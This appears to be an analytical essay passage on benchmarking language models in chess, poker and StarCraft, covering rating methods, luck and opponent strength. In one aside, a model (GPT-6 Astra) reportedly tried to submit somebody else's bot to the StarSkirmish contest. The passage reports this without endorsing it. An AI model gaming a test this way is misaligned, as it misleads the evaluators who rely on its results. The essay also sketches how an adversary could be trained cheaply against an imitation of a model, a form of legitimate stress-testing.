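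The first Game Arena contest gave the models no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. Kimi K2 lost its quarter-final to OpenAI's o3 by failing to produce legal moves, so o3 advanced without having to play much chess. *ChessArena* (2025), a separate test, ran over 800 games. When o3 had no list of legal moves to choose from, 51% of its replies were in an unusable format and another 1.6% contained illegal moves. It still ranked second, behind Maia-1100, a chess program that plays like a human amateur. No language model beat Maia-1100, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

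These percentages count replies, not games, so they don't show how many results depended on formatting. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers a better way to report such contests, with separate estimates of how often a model's games end early through timeouts or repeated invalid moves and how often the model wins the games that finish properly. A model could then rank high for reliability without getting credit for good chess. The study applied this method to about 38,000 matches between 57 models and some human players in 30 games.

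Ratings within a pool also need to be compared with those of players outside it. Chessdom estimates o3's human rating at 1686 and that of the runner-up, Grok 4, at 1395. It notes that programs need about 3000 to enter the leading computer chess championship. The best entrant was therefore at the level of a decent club player. *LLM CHESS* (2025) makes the comparison directly by having the stronger models play a chess engine at several levels of difficulty.

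Newer models have since overtaken these. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that by February Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess table, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. They also led in Werewolf, a persuasion game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The platform uses an "equilibrium rating" instead of Elo for Werewolf. This makes sense for a game with eight players in two teams, but the rating still covers only the models that took part.

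### Poker against each other and against an equilibrium

Luck makes poker results much noisier than chess results, and the number of hands played varies widely between contests. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* covers a five-day event that o3 won; tbreak gives its length as 3,799 hands. Over that many hands, a strong professional's edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would be worth only 190 big blinds, which one or two large pots could cancel. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* and Game Arena's poker competition are larger, and *Poker Arena* (2026) is smaller. In all of these contests, the models play only each other. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead tests each model against a program that plays close to equilibrium.

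| Contest | Entrants | Hands | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day event | 9 | 3,799 | One another |
| *Poker Arena* | 7 | 1,000, in 50 tournaments | One another |
| Vals AI | 17 | 20,000, at ten-seat tables | One another |
| *Game Arena* | 10 | 20,000 per pair | One another |
| Provost and colleagues | 14 | 5,000 each | A near-equilibrium program |

*LLM Poker Arena*, a small hobby project, shows how much one weak entrant can affect the results. GPT-5 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands, while professionals hope for 5 to 10. The six models' winnings and losses add up to zero, and DeepSeek accounted for 88% of the losses. It lost 318 big blinds per 100 hands, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand in a two-player game. GPT-5 may have played well, but much of its profit probably depended on DeepSeek being at the table.

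Even within one pool, the choice of measure can change the winner. In *Poker Arena*, Claude won the most chips but ranked fifth on an average of nine measures of playing ability. Grok ranked first on that average and second in chips.

Provost and colleagues avoid the problem of weak opponents. They also use a correction that removes much of the luck, so that 5,000 hands tell them about as much as 50,000 would without it. Every model lost:

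| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −31 |
| Grok 4 | −60 |
| Always folds | −65 |
| GPT-4 | −136 |

Grok 4 had finished third of nine in the five-day event, but here it did about as badly as a player that folds every hand. The comparison is inexact because the two formats differ and luck can still affect results a lot over 3,799 hands. It does show that a high rank among other language models is weak evidence of skill at poker. The table also shows rapid progress, since GPT-5.3 lost less than an eighth as much as GPT-4. These results are from March 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

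Some of the losses came from GPT-5.3 misreading its own cards. In about 2% of hands, it took two cards of different suits to be the same suit, or the reverse, and the error carried through the rest of the hand.

*PokerSkill* (2026), which also tests language models against this program, argues that a weaker opponent would reveal less about how well they can play. That is right, but a near-equilibrium opponent doesn't expose one kind of weakness. Provost and colleagues distinguish actions that a perfect player would never take from good actions taken too often or too rarely. Mistakes of the second kind lose nothing against an opponent that sticks to equilibrium, just as always playing paper breaks even against perfect play in rock-paper-scissors. Before the shared cards appeared, for example, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it did.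 The benchmark's program doesn't exploit this habit because it never adapts to its opponent. Provost and colleagues say the models are probably much more exploitable than their scores suggest, and they hope to add an opponent that adapts.

None of the opponents in these contests learned specifically to beat the model under test. One obstacle to training such an opponent is cost. *PokerSkill* reports that GPT-5.5 costs about 30 cents a hand at its highest reasoning setting, so an adversary that needed a million practice hands would cost about $300,000 in fees. The ring adversary played roughly that many games against KataGo. An attacker could save money by first training against a cheaper imitation of the model, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with people, and then checking the result in a few thousand hands against the model itself.

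### Practising against the scoring opponents

StarSkirmish, the StarCraft contest in which GPT-6 Astra tried to submit somebody else's bot, compares language models with an outside standard. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes the first version, from September. Ten models wrote five bots each, which entered alongside nine competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots. Every pair played six games, for a total of 11,346, and McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the results. Language models wrote 50 of the 62 entrants, so many of the bots were closely related.

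The October version scores each model by its bots' average win rate against human-written StarCraft bots. GPT-6 Astra came first, but *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports that Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written bots.

This scoring method stops related bots from inflating each other's ratings, but it may introduce another bias. During the hour they have to write a bot, the models can practise against bots from the same roster that later determines their score. McPheeters found that the amount of practice against the seven strongest roster bots best predicted a model's score. Those models may have learned to play better StarCraft, or just the habits of seven particular programs. A capable model may also be more likely to choose hard practice opponents. Reserving a few strong bots for scoring would help to separate these explanations.
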